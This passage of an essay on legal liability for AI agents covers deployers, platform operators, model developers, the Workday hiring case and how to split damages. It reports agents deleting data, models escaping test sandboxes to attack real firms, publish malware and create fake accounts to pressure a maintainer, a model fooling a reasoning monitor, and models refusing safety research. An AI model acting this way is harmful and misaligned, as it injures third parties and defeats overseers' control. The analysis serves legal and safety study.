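Drift is hardest to judge when it happens gradually. Suppose a parcel company asks an agent at 9 p.m. to cut its cloud bill by a fifth before morning. The agent deletes some empty disks, then moves the company's test servers to smaller machines. At 1 a.m. it is still short of the target and finds that old delivery records take up most of the storage. At 3 a.m. it deletes every record more than a year old, including the signatures a pharmacy needs to prove it delivered its customers' medicines.

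In a similar near miss at Anthropic, Claude tried during a long session to shut down programs across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running together) and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

To classify the harmful step, Yao would ask four things about the log:

1. Did a person set a goal?
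2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

The parcel company set the goal of reducing its bill, and deleting records does that. Under Yao's rule, this counts as collaborative planning, even though nobody at the company would have wanted what the agent was doing by 3 a.m. The company chose the goal but not the means, so the platform operator would probably be liable for letting the agent delete the records without confirmation.

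It can be very hard to tell a bad means from a new aim. If the agent had instead rented the company's idle servers to strangers, a lawyer could describe this as either a way to reduce the net bill or an unrelated business. Under Yao's framework, that description could determine whether the operator is liable even if it took care, and whether the parcel company owes anything.

The chain of subgoals also includes text the model wrote about itself, which is no more reliable than the agent's "confession" at PocketOS. The tool calls are better evidence because they show what the agent read and ran.

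The question about high-risk boundaries is more useful than the classification. Deleting the records was irreversible and could harm the pharmacy, so the operator should have stopped the deletion under either classification. Nobody at the parcel company was awake to answer a prompt, but the agent could have moved the records to cheaper storage or left the deletion until morning.

Yao's framework may also assign deployers too little liability. Someone who hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods, but anyone harmed can still sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money, so Yao puts the company that built it in the contractor's place. A deployer could then reduce what it owes by giving the agent a vague instruction and leaving it unsupervised, the kind of escape Kolt warns about in agency law. Yao partly addresses this by assigning more fault to users who knowingly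 gave an agent broad freedom.

### Workday and the rejected job applicants

American courts have begun to consider whether a software company can be liable for decisions its customers delegate to it. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He says all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

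Federal employment law defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Mobley argued that employers had made Workday their legal agent by handing it part of the hiring process. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to proceed. According to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), she rejected a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone meant it to. The case can therefore go ahead without anyone deciding whether software has intentions.

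She contrasted the alleged screening with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer makes the decision and the software only carries it out. Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

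Chang turns this into a test of "decisional weight". A company that supplies a searchable database of candidates has none, while a company whose software rejects people before a human sees them has a lot. If the software only makes recommendations, its weight depends on how recruiters use them, and recommendations that recruiters could ignore but almost never do carry as much weight as decisions.

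By the same reasoning, an agent's platform operator can't escape responsibility just by showing the user an approval prompt. But a high approval rate isn't enough to show that users, whether recruiters or programmers, have stopped deciding, because the recommendations might be good. A court would need evidence of what people do when the software is wrong, such as the results of Anthropic's experiment.

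In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. She held that Workday would be liable for its own conduct on the employers' behalf, whether or not they were liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended.

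The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader nationwide classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

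Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It says that each customer turns on and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that holds up, it will be hard to show that the software made a difference.

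No court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated. When ruling on the agency theory, Lin assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges do early in a case.

Even if Mobley wins, his case would help the car rental businesses that lost their bookings only a little, because it depends on employment laws that expressly cover an employer's agents. A rental business suing Cursor would have no such law to rely on and would have to show that Cursor itself was negligent or sold a defective product.

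### Is an agent platform like an online marketplace?

Product liability might help, because it can be strict and can reach companies that didn't make the product. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), a California Court of Appeal case, Angela Bolger said that a replacement laptop battery she bought on Amazon from a third-party seller, Lenoge, exploded and burned her. Amazon argued that it only ran the marketplace and that Lenoge was the seller.

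The court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable if the battery was defective. Amazon had "placed itself between Lenoge and Bolger in the chain of distribution", as Justia's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* quotes the decision. It had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. Plaintiff Magazine's *Bolger v. Amazon* adds the practical reason that Amazon would often be the only company in the chain that an injured buyer could reach.

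Another California appeals court followed *Bolger* in *Loomis v. Amazon*, a case about a hoverboard. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, Justice Wiley wrote a separate opinion defending the result as a way to minimise the social cost of accidents, because Amazon was well placed to prevent them. His reasoning is close to the economic case for a gatekeeper. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend the law. Butler, another law firm, notes that Amazon won a federal appeal in 2019 because it did not meet the traditional definition of a seller.

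An agent platform resembles Amazon in several ways. Cursor put itself between Anthropic and PocketOS, chose which models to offer, charged for the product and set the permissions. Cursor can also press a model developer for improvements, as Amazon can press a seller. It may have more control than Amazon did over how the product behaves, because every action the agent takes passes through Cursor's software, while Amazon did not handle the battery after shipping it.

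But a court could easily distinguish the two. Strict product liability developed for physical goods, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. This liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so a business that has lost only bookings and income will usually need another kind of claim. The victim also has to show a defect. A battery that explodes in normal use is defective, but a general-purpose agent that makes one bad deletion in a million actions may not be, especially if the deployer gave it a powerful token and switched off the confirmation prompts.

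*Bolger* is therefore a better argument against an operator that shipped no serious check than against one whose reasonable check failed. Making an operator pay the whole loss when a reasonable check fails would also bring back the over-blocking problem.

### Competition, contracts and software with no operator

Operators compete to interrupt users less. Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and says the feature lets agents work longer without supervision. In this case, the product that interrupts less also seems to be safer. But an operator could get the same sales benefit by removing prompts without adding any safeguards, and most customers couldn't tell the difference. Requiring operators to publish test results like Anthropic's would help, as long as someone else designed the tests.

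Contracts can also weaken an operator's incentive to check. Software companies commonly cap their liability to a customer, often at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a customer on a $200-a-month plan could recover at most $2,400, even if the agent had destroyed its business. A company in PocketOS's position might recover almost nothing from its platform operator.

A stranger who never agreed to that limit on liability can still sue the operator. The operator may then rely on an indemnity, the deployer's promise to repay whatever the operator has to pay to others. Chang sees nothing wrong with this, since the law can make a vendor answer to victims while the vendor and its customers negotiate who bears the cost. That works for a large bank with its own lawyers, but a three-person firm accepts the operator's terms without negotiating.

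But an indemnity is worthless if the deployer can't pay. The operator then has to bear the loss itself, so it still has a reason to check in the cases where the deployer has the least reason to be careful. A legislature could preserve that incentive in other cases by making indemnity clauses unenforceable when the permission system itself was at fault.

Many operators can't pay damages either. A few programmers can build an agent on another company's model and have thousands of users before they have any assets. Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy. Shavell's condition is that insurers must be able to see how careful a customer is, which may be easier with operators than with deployers because an insurer can test a permission system before setting the premium. Yao suggests lower premiums for products that meet the Reasonable Agent standard, though insurers will have little claims history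 at first.

Some agents have no platform operator. Anyone can run OpenClaw, the program behind the gym bookings, on their own computer. In another of Yao's cases, a volunteer who maintains a software project rejected a code change from an agent running in a similar setup. The agent wrote and published a personal attack on him, and the person who had set up the agent hadn't read the post. No company could have held the post back for review.

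A deployer who runs free software takes on the operator's job, usually without the operator's expertise. Holding commercial operators liable might push people towards free software if it makes paid products more expensive or restrictive. The volunteers who write free software could ship it with cautious defaults, but they can't stop users from changing them and would rarely be able to pay damages.

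These deployers often still rent the model from a large company, as the man at the gym did, and the choice of model can matter more than the permission system. Anthropic commissioned a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automatic review reduced its rate to 5.83%, still far higher than the rate for Anthropic's models without review. The firm had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they may not have suited both companies' models equally well. The test also covered only hijacking, not agents' own mistakes.

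## Model developers as gatekeepers

An agent built on free software may have no platform operator, but it still uses a model that a company trained. If the company trained the model to refuse an action, the agent will probably refuse it on a personal laptop as well as in a commercial product. Better training can therefore affect agents that no operator's permission system covers.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect all of them, but it couldn't inspect millions of deployers. These companies can also afford to pay damages. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning trillion-dollar stock market listings. An article in Lawfare adds that developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. If a change to training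 costs £10 million and customers use the model for a billion tasks, the change costs a penny per task. The developer is an obvious candidate for the residual liability that Hay and Spier studied, because it could pay what a bankrupt deployer can't.

### Refusing an action or cutting off a customer

A developer can train the model to refuse some actions. The developer can also monitor how customers use the model, and block a request or close an account.

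Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score rewards only finishing the task, the model learns to finish it by whatever means work. To teach the model to refuse, the developer has to include tasks on which it scores best by stopping or asking.

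A trained refusal resembles the bookkeeper's informal veto. It applies to a particular action just before the agent takes it, can draw on everything the agent has read so far, and may cover mistakes that nobody listed in advance. But the same model may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time, whereas a bank's server rejects every payment that a token doesn't authorize.

Developers can monitor how a model is used from outside the model itself. When a customer rents a model from its developer, every request passes through the developer's computers, where a classifier can stop it or an investigator can read it later. The developer sees many customers at once, so it may recognise a pattern that no single bank or cloud host could. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case, in which the company's investigators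 identified spies misusing its models and disrupted their campaign.

Closing a spy's account fits Kraakman's original theory, because spies are deliberate wrongdoers who need the developer's cooperation. Closing accounts does little about honest mistakes. For example, nobody would have been better off if Anthropic had closed PocketOS's account the day after the deletion.

### Subordinates who refuse unlawful orders

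*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed legal argument for building refusal into agents. It proposes agents that serve their users loyally but won't break the law for them, and contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user.

Their argument starts from the people who carry out orders. Under agency law, a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions, and one who follows an unlawful instruction is still personally liable. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. A company director who deliberately makes the company break the law breaches a duty to the company. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. These subordinates can block an order much as a human intermediary can, and they have a legal duty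 to support their refusal. Replacing them with obedient software would remove a protection that the law has always assumed.

Liability can also disappear, as in one of their examples. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden under a civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". A state with strong immunity from lawsuits wouldn't have to pay either. The prisoner's best protection would be a model that refused to forge the note.

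O'Keefe and colleagues think their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when the law should require law-following agents elsewhere. They would require anyone who wants to deploy an agent in high-stakes government work to show beforehand that it follows the law. That duty could formally fall on the deployer, but a deployer such as a prison service can't retrain a model, so in practice it would have to buy one from a developer that had already trained it to follow the law.

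The most obvious objection is that the law is often vague. It forbids "unreasonable" conduct, for example, and an agent can't consult a lawyer before every step. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule. It would have to disregard favourable rulings obtained by means such as hiding the evidence or bribing the judge. But some legal questions, especially about what governments may do, are unlikely to reach a court.

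Vague standards may be less of a problem than they seem. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss a study that found language models judge reasonableness much as people do. Like human jurors, the models cared more about whether a precaution is common than about whether it is worth its cost. So models can apply a vague standard about as well as a jury in at least some cases. They would also make the same mistakes as a jury, and a developer would spread those mistakes to every agent that used the model.

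The risk of wrong refusals is harder to dismiss. The workshop's participants pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An agent that refused every technical violation would enforce some rules more strictly than legislators intended. Refusals could also be discriminatory. A model that had learned that men commit more violent crime than women might refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may turn out to be illegal, but leave open how much legal risk it should run.

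Another problem is that many of the harmful actions agents take by mistake are legal, so a developer that trained its model only to obey the law would replace just part of the old veto. The furniture shop's agent breaks no law when it pays the fraudulent invoice, but the bookkeeper could refuse to pay simply because the invoice looked odd. A company is also entitled to delete its own database. A law-following agent would have been more useful at the gym, since exploiting a flaw to remove a stranger's booking may well break a law against hacking. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed and scale.

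### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, several developers' models broke into real organisations' computers during tests. These were severe tests of the models' training to refuse harmful requests, because the testers had often asked the models to attack something and had switched off other safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models then entered Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents involved at 700. It says OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also entered a nonpublic Australian government health portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. It also says Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May.

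Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three intrusions by its Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

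Anthropic studied the first three cases in detail. Its researchers restarted each model partway through the incident, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether it would act differently.

| Model | How it treated its target | What it did when restarted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous |
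| An internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped when it found the mistake | Kept attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the fictional target's name | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |

Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

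Anthropic attributes this behaviour to what it calls biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and recklessness, meaning that it keeps trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked because they thought their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it conceded that it had inferred too much from what the models wrote, which is the same mistake people made with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

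The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

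AISI had relied partly on the models' training. It hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, and later said, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. Other deployers may make the same mistake. If a developer advertises a careful model, its customers have less reason to write careful instructions, so some of the benefit of the training disappears.

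AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar but less pronounced in other companies' models. A developer therefore has to test what a model does, because asking it whether an action is wrong can't confirm that it will refuse.

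### Are newer models better?

In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI also found fewer attacks by newer Claude models, which more often said they were being tested. The two organisations disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test.

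If the models improved because they recognised the test, the improvement might disappear in real work. But the newer models in Anthropic's test did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back from a real target. More simulated tests won't easily settle the disagreement, which is about how the models behave outside simulations.

Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. When it added more training tasks aimed at good behaviour, biased reasoning fell on a test that the model had not trained on. But Anthropic could not trace the original fault to a single root cause, and its testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. Developers can apparently improve a model's refusals without being able to predict when those refusals will fail.

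Even a 30% failure rate would be far too high for an agent with access to a bank account. Ordinary deployers should see a lower rate, since they don't tell their agents to attack anything, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

In all these incidents, either the developer or the tester deployed the model. OpenAI trained the models that entered Hugging Face, ran them and set their task, so a rule that covered only deployers would have covered OpenAI anyway. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for making developers pay for what their customers' agents do. AISI's test is closer to that situation because Anthropic made the model and AISI ran it. If the software maintainer had suffered a loss, a court would have had to weigh Anthropic's training against AISI's decisions to allow internet access and switch off the filters.

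### Would monitoring have stopped the intrusions?

Those filters matter because Anthropic's other safeguards did much better than the models' own refusals. Anthropic tested the safeguards on the three main incidents and found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while the auto mode classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors that can interrupt a model while it works also caught the behaviour reliably.

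Another kind of monitor reads the model's written reasoning afterwards. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor as well as the model. For example, if a model fails to refuse 30% of harmful actions and a monitor misses 10%, 3% get past both when the failures are independent. Up to 10% could get past both if the same misleading text causes both failures. A developer that wants two real safeguards should have one of them check the actions without relying on the model's explanation.

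### Strict liability or negligence

A victim of an intrusion may struggle to find a law that applies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil worries that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concluded in December that essential gaps remain, especially in the liability of model developers.

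Weil proposed strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already treat blasting with explosives this way, so a company that blasts rock must pay for the damage however careful it was. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a leading model is uncommon, and a model that could help disable a power grid might be dangerous enough to qualify. The category is a poor fit for everyday mistakes such as a lost car booking, which cause no physical harm.

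Weil would also let courts add punitive damages when an incident that did little harm came close to becoming an uninsurable disaster. That could matter for incidents like those of 2026, where the potential harm may have far exceeded the cost of any repairs.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to prove that a developer was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, which is difficult while the industry is still working out which safety practices are reasonable. Calo thinks the threat of negligence claims can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Weil and Calo don't necessarily disagree, since Weil is recommending a rule and Calo is predicting what judges will do without new legislation.

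Some workshop participants were less hopeful about the example of computer security. Developers insure themselves against claims, and cybersecurity insurers do not seem to have got their customers to improve their security.

Lior, whose analogy with employers would make deployers strictly liable, told Axios that leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She thinks the companies that host or deploy a model should share liability when their choices contribute to the harm. She also thinks victims can win in court without understanding how a model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same inference works for a model that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it is weaker for a deleted disk, because customers delete disks deliberately every day.

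Negligence liability also gives developers a reason to learn less about the dangers of their models. Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5 would help the next victim prove that the company knew of the danger. A developer that investigated or published less would leave less evidence. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for leading developers and "in certain respects perverse", because society relies so heavily on them to discover the risks. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating properly. Strict liability would reduce the problem, since a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger, but victims could still use its reports to work out whom to sue.

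American politicians have proposed both approaches. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable". That policy will work only if the gaps in existing law are smaller than Weil and Rossini think.

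Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The European policy institute interface considers this a valuable parallel for AI agents. The parallel fits a company that sells a complete agent better than one that supplies only the model, because a carmaker controls the brakes as well as the software, while a model developer may have no say over which tools a customer connects.

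### The official inquiries

More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). They could act under existing laws on consumer protection, privacy or computer crime. The request keeps those options open but is not an accusation that anyone broke a law.

In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to fix any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. If companies comply, outsiders will learn about more incidents. That would help with the duty to explain, which Cursor and Anthropic neglected after the PocketOS deletion.

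### Which database is live?

A model developer usually does not know local facts, such as which of PocketOS's databases was live, so it cannot train the model on them.

One reply is that the developer doesn't need to know, because the agent can look it up or ask. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7 partly supports this, because the model attacked much less often when it had clues about what nobody had authorised. Mythos 5 responded far less to similar evidence, so whether the reply holds depends on the model. It also fails if the facts aren't written anywhere the agent can read. When an agent has only a disk's ID and the user is asleep, the best it can do is leave the disk alone.

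A liable developer could improve on this by contractually requiring platform operators to tell the model which systems are live. The reply therefore works when somebody has recorded the relevant facts, but the developer still relies on other companies and the deployer to do so.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer can't monitor it, update it or take it back. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on such a model, rents computers from a cloud company to run it, and harms another firm.

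A developer might try to make a model safe before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 on models that work with proteins. The method was effective and selective, but its effects might not last after fine-tuning. Leaving out material is even less promising for preventing agents' everyday mistakes, because an agent that can delete old files for its user can also delete the wrong ones.

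O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using chips that run only agents that an official or private body has certified as law-following. Nobody has yet built such a system for agents, and it would not affect chips that people already own.

Training can prevent accidents with open-weight models, even though monitoring can't. It won't stop a determined criminal, but most people who download a model aren't criminals, and someone who uses an agent to tidy their files has no reason to remove a refusal that protects those files. Holding the developer liable for every later use would be much harder to justify, because strangers may have altered the model in ways the developer couldn't see or prevent. Such liability might also persuade developers to stop publishing weights, which would deprive careful users of a free product.

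### When the model refuses too much

A developer's greatest advantage is that one change reaches every agent, but this also multiplies the developer's errors. A bookkeeper who is too suspicious makes one shop pay its suppliers late, while the same fault in a model simultaneously affects every business that uses it.

Consider a model whose agents take 100 million actions a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. New training makes the model refuse half of the harmful actions and one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. This prevents 500 harmful actions a day but wrongly blocks about 100,000 others, or 200 for each harm prevented. If a wrong refusal costs the user £2 of time, the training is worthwhile as long as the average harm costs more than £400. It would therefore be worthwhile for preventing deleted databases but not duplicate book orders, so a developer should train different refusals for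 different kinds of action.

A developer may misjudge which tasks its models should refuse. For instance, when testers had two Claude models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, both often refused to help with safety research because of concerns about its direction and scope.

Competition provides some protection, because a customer whose agent keeps refusing reasonable requests can switch to another model. But there are only a few leading developers, and if they all respond to the same liability rule by making their models more cautious, customers will have little choice.

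A developer could also train the model to ask the user instead of refusing. A needless question is much less disruptive than a mistaken refusal if the user replies in a few seconds. In the example, though, this would add 100,000 needless questions a day to the prompts that users already approve without much thought.

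## Dividing responsibility among several companies

Often, more than one company could have prevented an agent's mistake, and a court may find several of them at fault. The court then has to decide how much each one owes and who covers the shortfall if one can't pay.

Suppose a car rental business wins £100,000 for lost bookings after an agent deletes its records. The court puts 60% of the blame on the deployer, 30% on the platform operator and 10% on the cloud host. If the law uses proportionate shares, also called several liability, the three companies owe £60,000, £30,000 and £10,000 respectively. The rental business has to collect from each of them, and if the deployer is bankrupt and can't pay, the rental business gets only £40,000.

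Under joint and several liability, the rental business can recover the full £100,000 from any one of the three companies. If it chooses the host, the host can then claim contribution from the other two, which means making them repay their shares. The host gets £30,000 from the operator and nothing from the bankrupt deployer, so it pays £70,000 although it was only 10% to blame.

*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) points out that, once contribution claims are over, each company has paid its own share under either joint or proportionate liability. That holds only if every company can pay. Joint liability is harsh on the host, but proportionate liability would leave £60,000 of the loss with the rental business, which did nothing wrong. Some American states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the blame exceeds a threshold,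 such as half.

Joint liability has much the same effect as the residual liability that Hay and Spier studied, because the other companies must cover whatever one company can't pay. A host that may have to pay a deployer's share has a reason to ask whether the deployer is insured.

### Gaps and duplicated checks

Early writing on gatekeepers mostly assumed that each deal had one gatekeeper, or that any gatekeeper could stop a fraud alone. Tuch (2010) argues in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal often depend on one another. Splitting the work among them leaves gaps that none of them covers. Tuch compares them to joint tortfeasors, people whose separate wrongs combine to cause one injury, and proposes reforms that would compel them to cooperate. His later article adds that their work can overlap.

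Companies that supply agents can leave gaps in the same way. A platform operator might remove some approval prompts because the model is supposed to ask before doing anything dangerous, while the model's developer trains it to ask less often because operators have permission systems. Each decision looks reasonable if the other company still has its safeguard in place.

Overlapping checks waste money and attention. If a user has to confirm the same deletion for the model, the operator's software and the cloud host, they will probably not read the third request. A second check is worth more when it catches mistakes the first one misses, which the human testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely did.

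### One check, or two halves of a check

The best way to divide liability depends on whether one company could have prevented the harm on its own. Suppose accidental deletions at a cloud host would cost third parties £60,000 a year. The platform operator could prevent all of this loss by requiring confirmation, or the host could do so by delaying deletions. Each check costs £40,000 a year, so it is worth having one but not both.

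Now suppose the £60,000 loss comes from agents changing live servers when the user meant a test server. The changes take effect at once, so a delay would not help. The operator knows what the user meant, and the host knows which servers are live. To catch the mistake, the operator has to label each request with the intended server type, and the host has to check the label against its records. Each step costs £20,000 a year, and neither works without the other.

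The table shows what the two companies would do under three rules if each considers only its own costs.

| Who pays for the loss | Deletions, where one check is enough | Live servers, where the check has two halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company pays half | Neither checks | Each does its half only if it expects the other to |
| The host pays everything | The host checks | The operator has no reason to do its half |
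| A company that skipped its part pays everything; if both skipped, they split the loss | Neither checks | Both do their halves |

If companies share the loss from a deletion, each would have to spend £40,000 on a check to avoid £30,000 in damages. Guttel and other co-authors describe the problem more generally. When any one party's care would be enough, each may hope that another will act, or reason that its share of the damages will be smaller than the cost of care. Making the host pay for the whole loss solves this, because the host would then spend £40,000 to avoid £60,000 in damages.

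For live servers, the third rule works because each company saves money by doing its part, whatever the other does. If the operator sends labels, a host that ignores them owes £60,000. If the operator doesn't send them, a host that isn't ready to read them owes £30,000, while one that is ready owes nothing. Doing its part would cost the host £20,000, which is less than it would otherwise owe in either case.

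A host with enough bargaining power could also get the labels on its own by refusing unlabeled requests. But a small host that did this might lose its customers to a competitor.

An older solution covers cases where one check is enough. Dillbary, a law professor, discusses a proposal by William Landes and Richard Posner, using the example of a restaurant and its gas supplier. The supplier can prevent an accident more cheaply, so the law holds both companies liable to the victim but makes the supplier reimburse the restaurant in full. This gives the supplier the full incentive to take care, and the victim can still claim from either company.

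A court may find it hard to tell whether one company could have prevented the harm alone or whether several would have had to combine what they knew. In the PocketOS deletion, a 48-hour delay at Railway would have saved the data by itself, although the case seemed to call for combining what Cursor and Railway knew. Before designing a system that needs two companies, it makes sense to look for a simple check that one can run alone.

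### When precautions only reduce the risk

In practice, precautions sometimes fail, and courts often make whoever was less careful pay a larger share of the damages. Guttel and Leshem show that when liability is strict, dividing damages this way can lead to too little care or too much. In their example, two companies each make one part of a product. A part has a two-in-three chance of being defective, or one in three if its maker spends $16 on care. Any accident costs consumers $90. If only one company takes care, the careless one pays two-thirds of the damages.

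Suppose an accident happens only if both parts are defective. If neither company takes care, the average loss is $40 and each pays $20. If one takes care, the average loss falls to $20, so spending $16 on care is worthwhile overall. But the careful company would pay $16 for care and $6.67 in damages, a total of $22.67, so each company is better off being careless.

If one defective part is enough to cause an accident, the average loss is $80 when neither company takes care, $70 when one does and $50 when both do. Adding the cost of care brings the totals to $80, $86 and $82, so the total is lowest when neither takes care. But a company that takes care while the other doesn't cuts its bill from $40 to $39.33, because it shifts damages to the other company. The other company then has to take care as well, and each pays $41 instead of $40.

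The division of damages matters less under negligence. In an example from Guttel and Leshem, two companies can prevent a $100 loss by spending $20 each, and the law would put 90% of the damages on one of them if both are careless. That company spends $20 to avoid paying $90. The other would then owe the full $100 if it were careless, so it spends $20 too. The third rule in the table works this way, and like any negligence rule, it depends on the court setting the right standard.

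### Europe's rules on defective products

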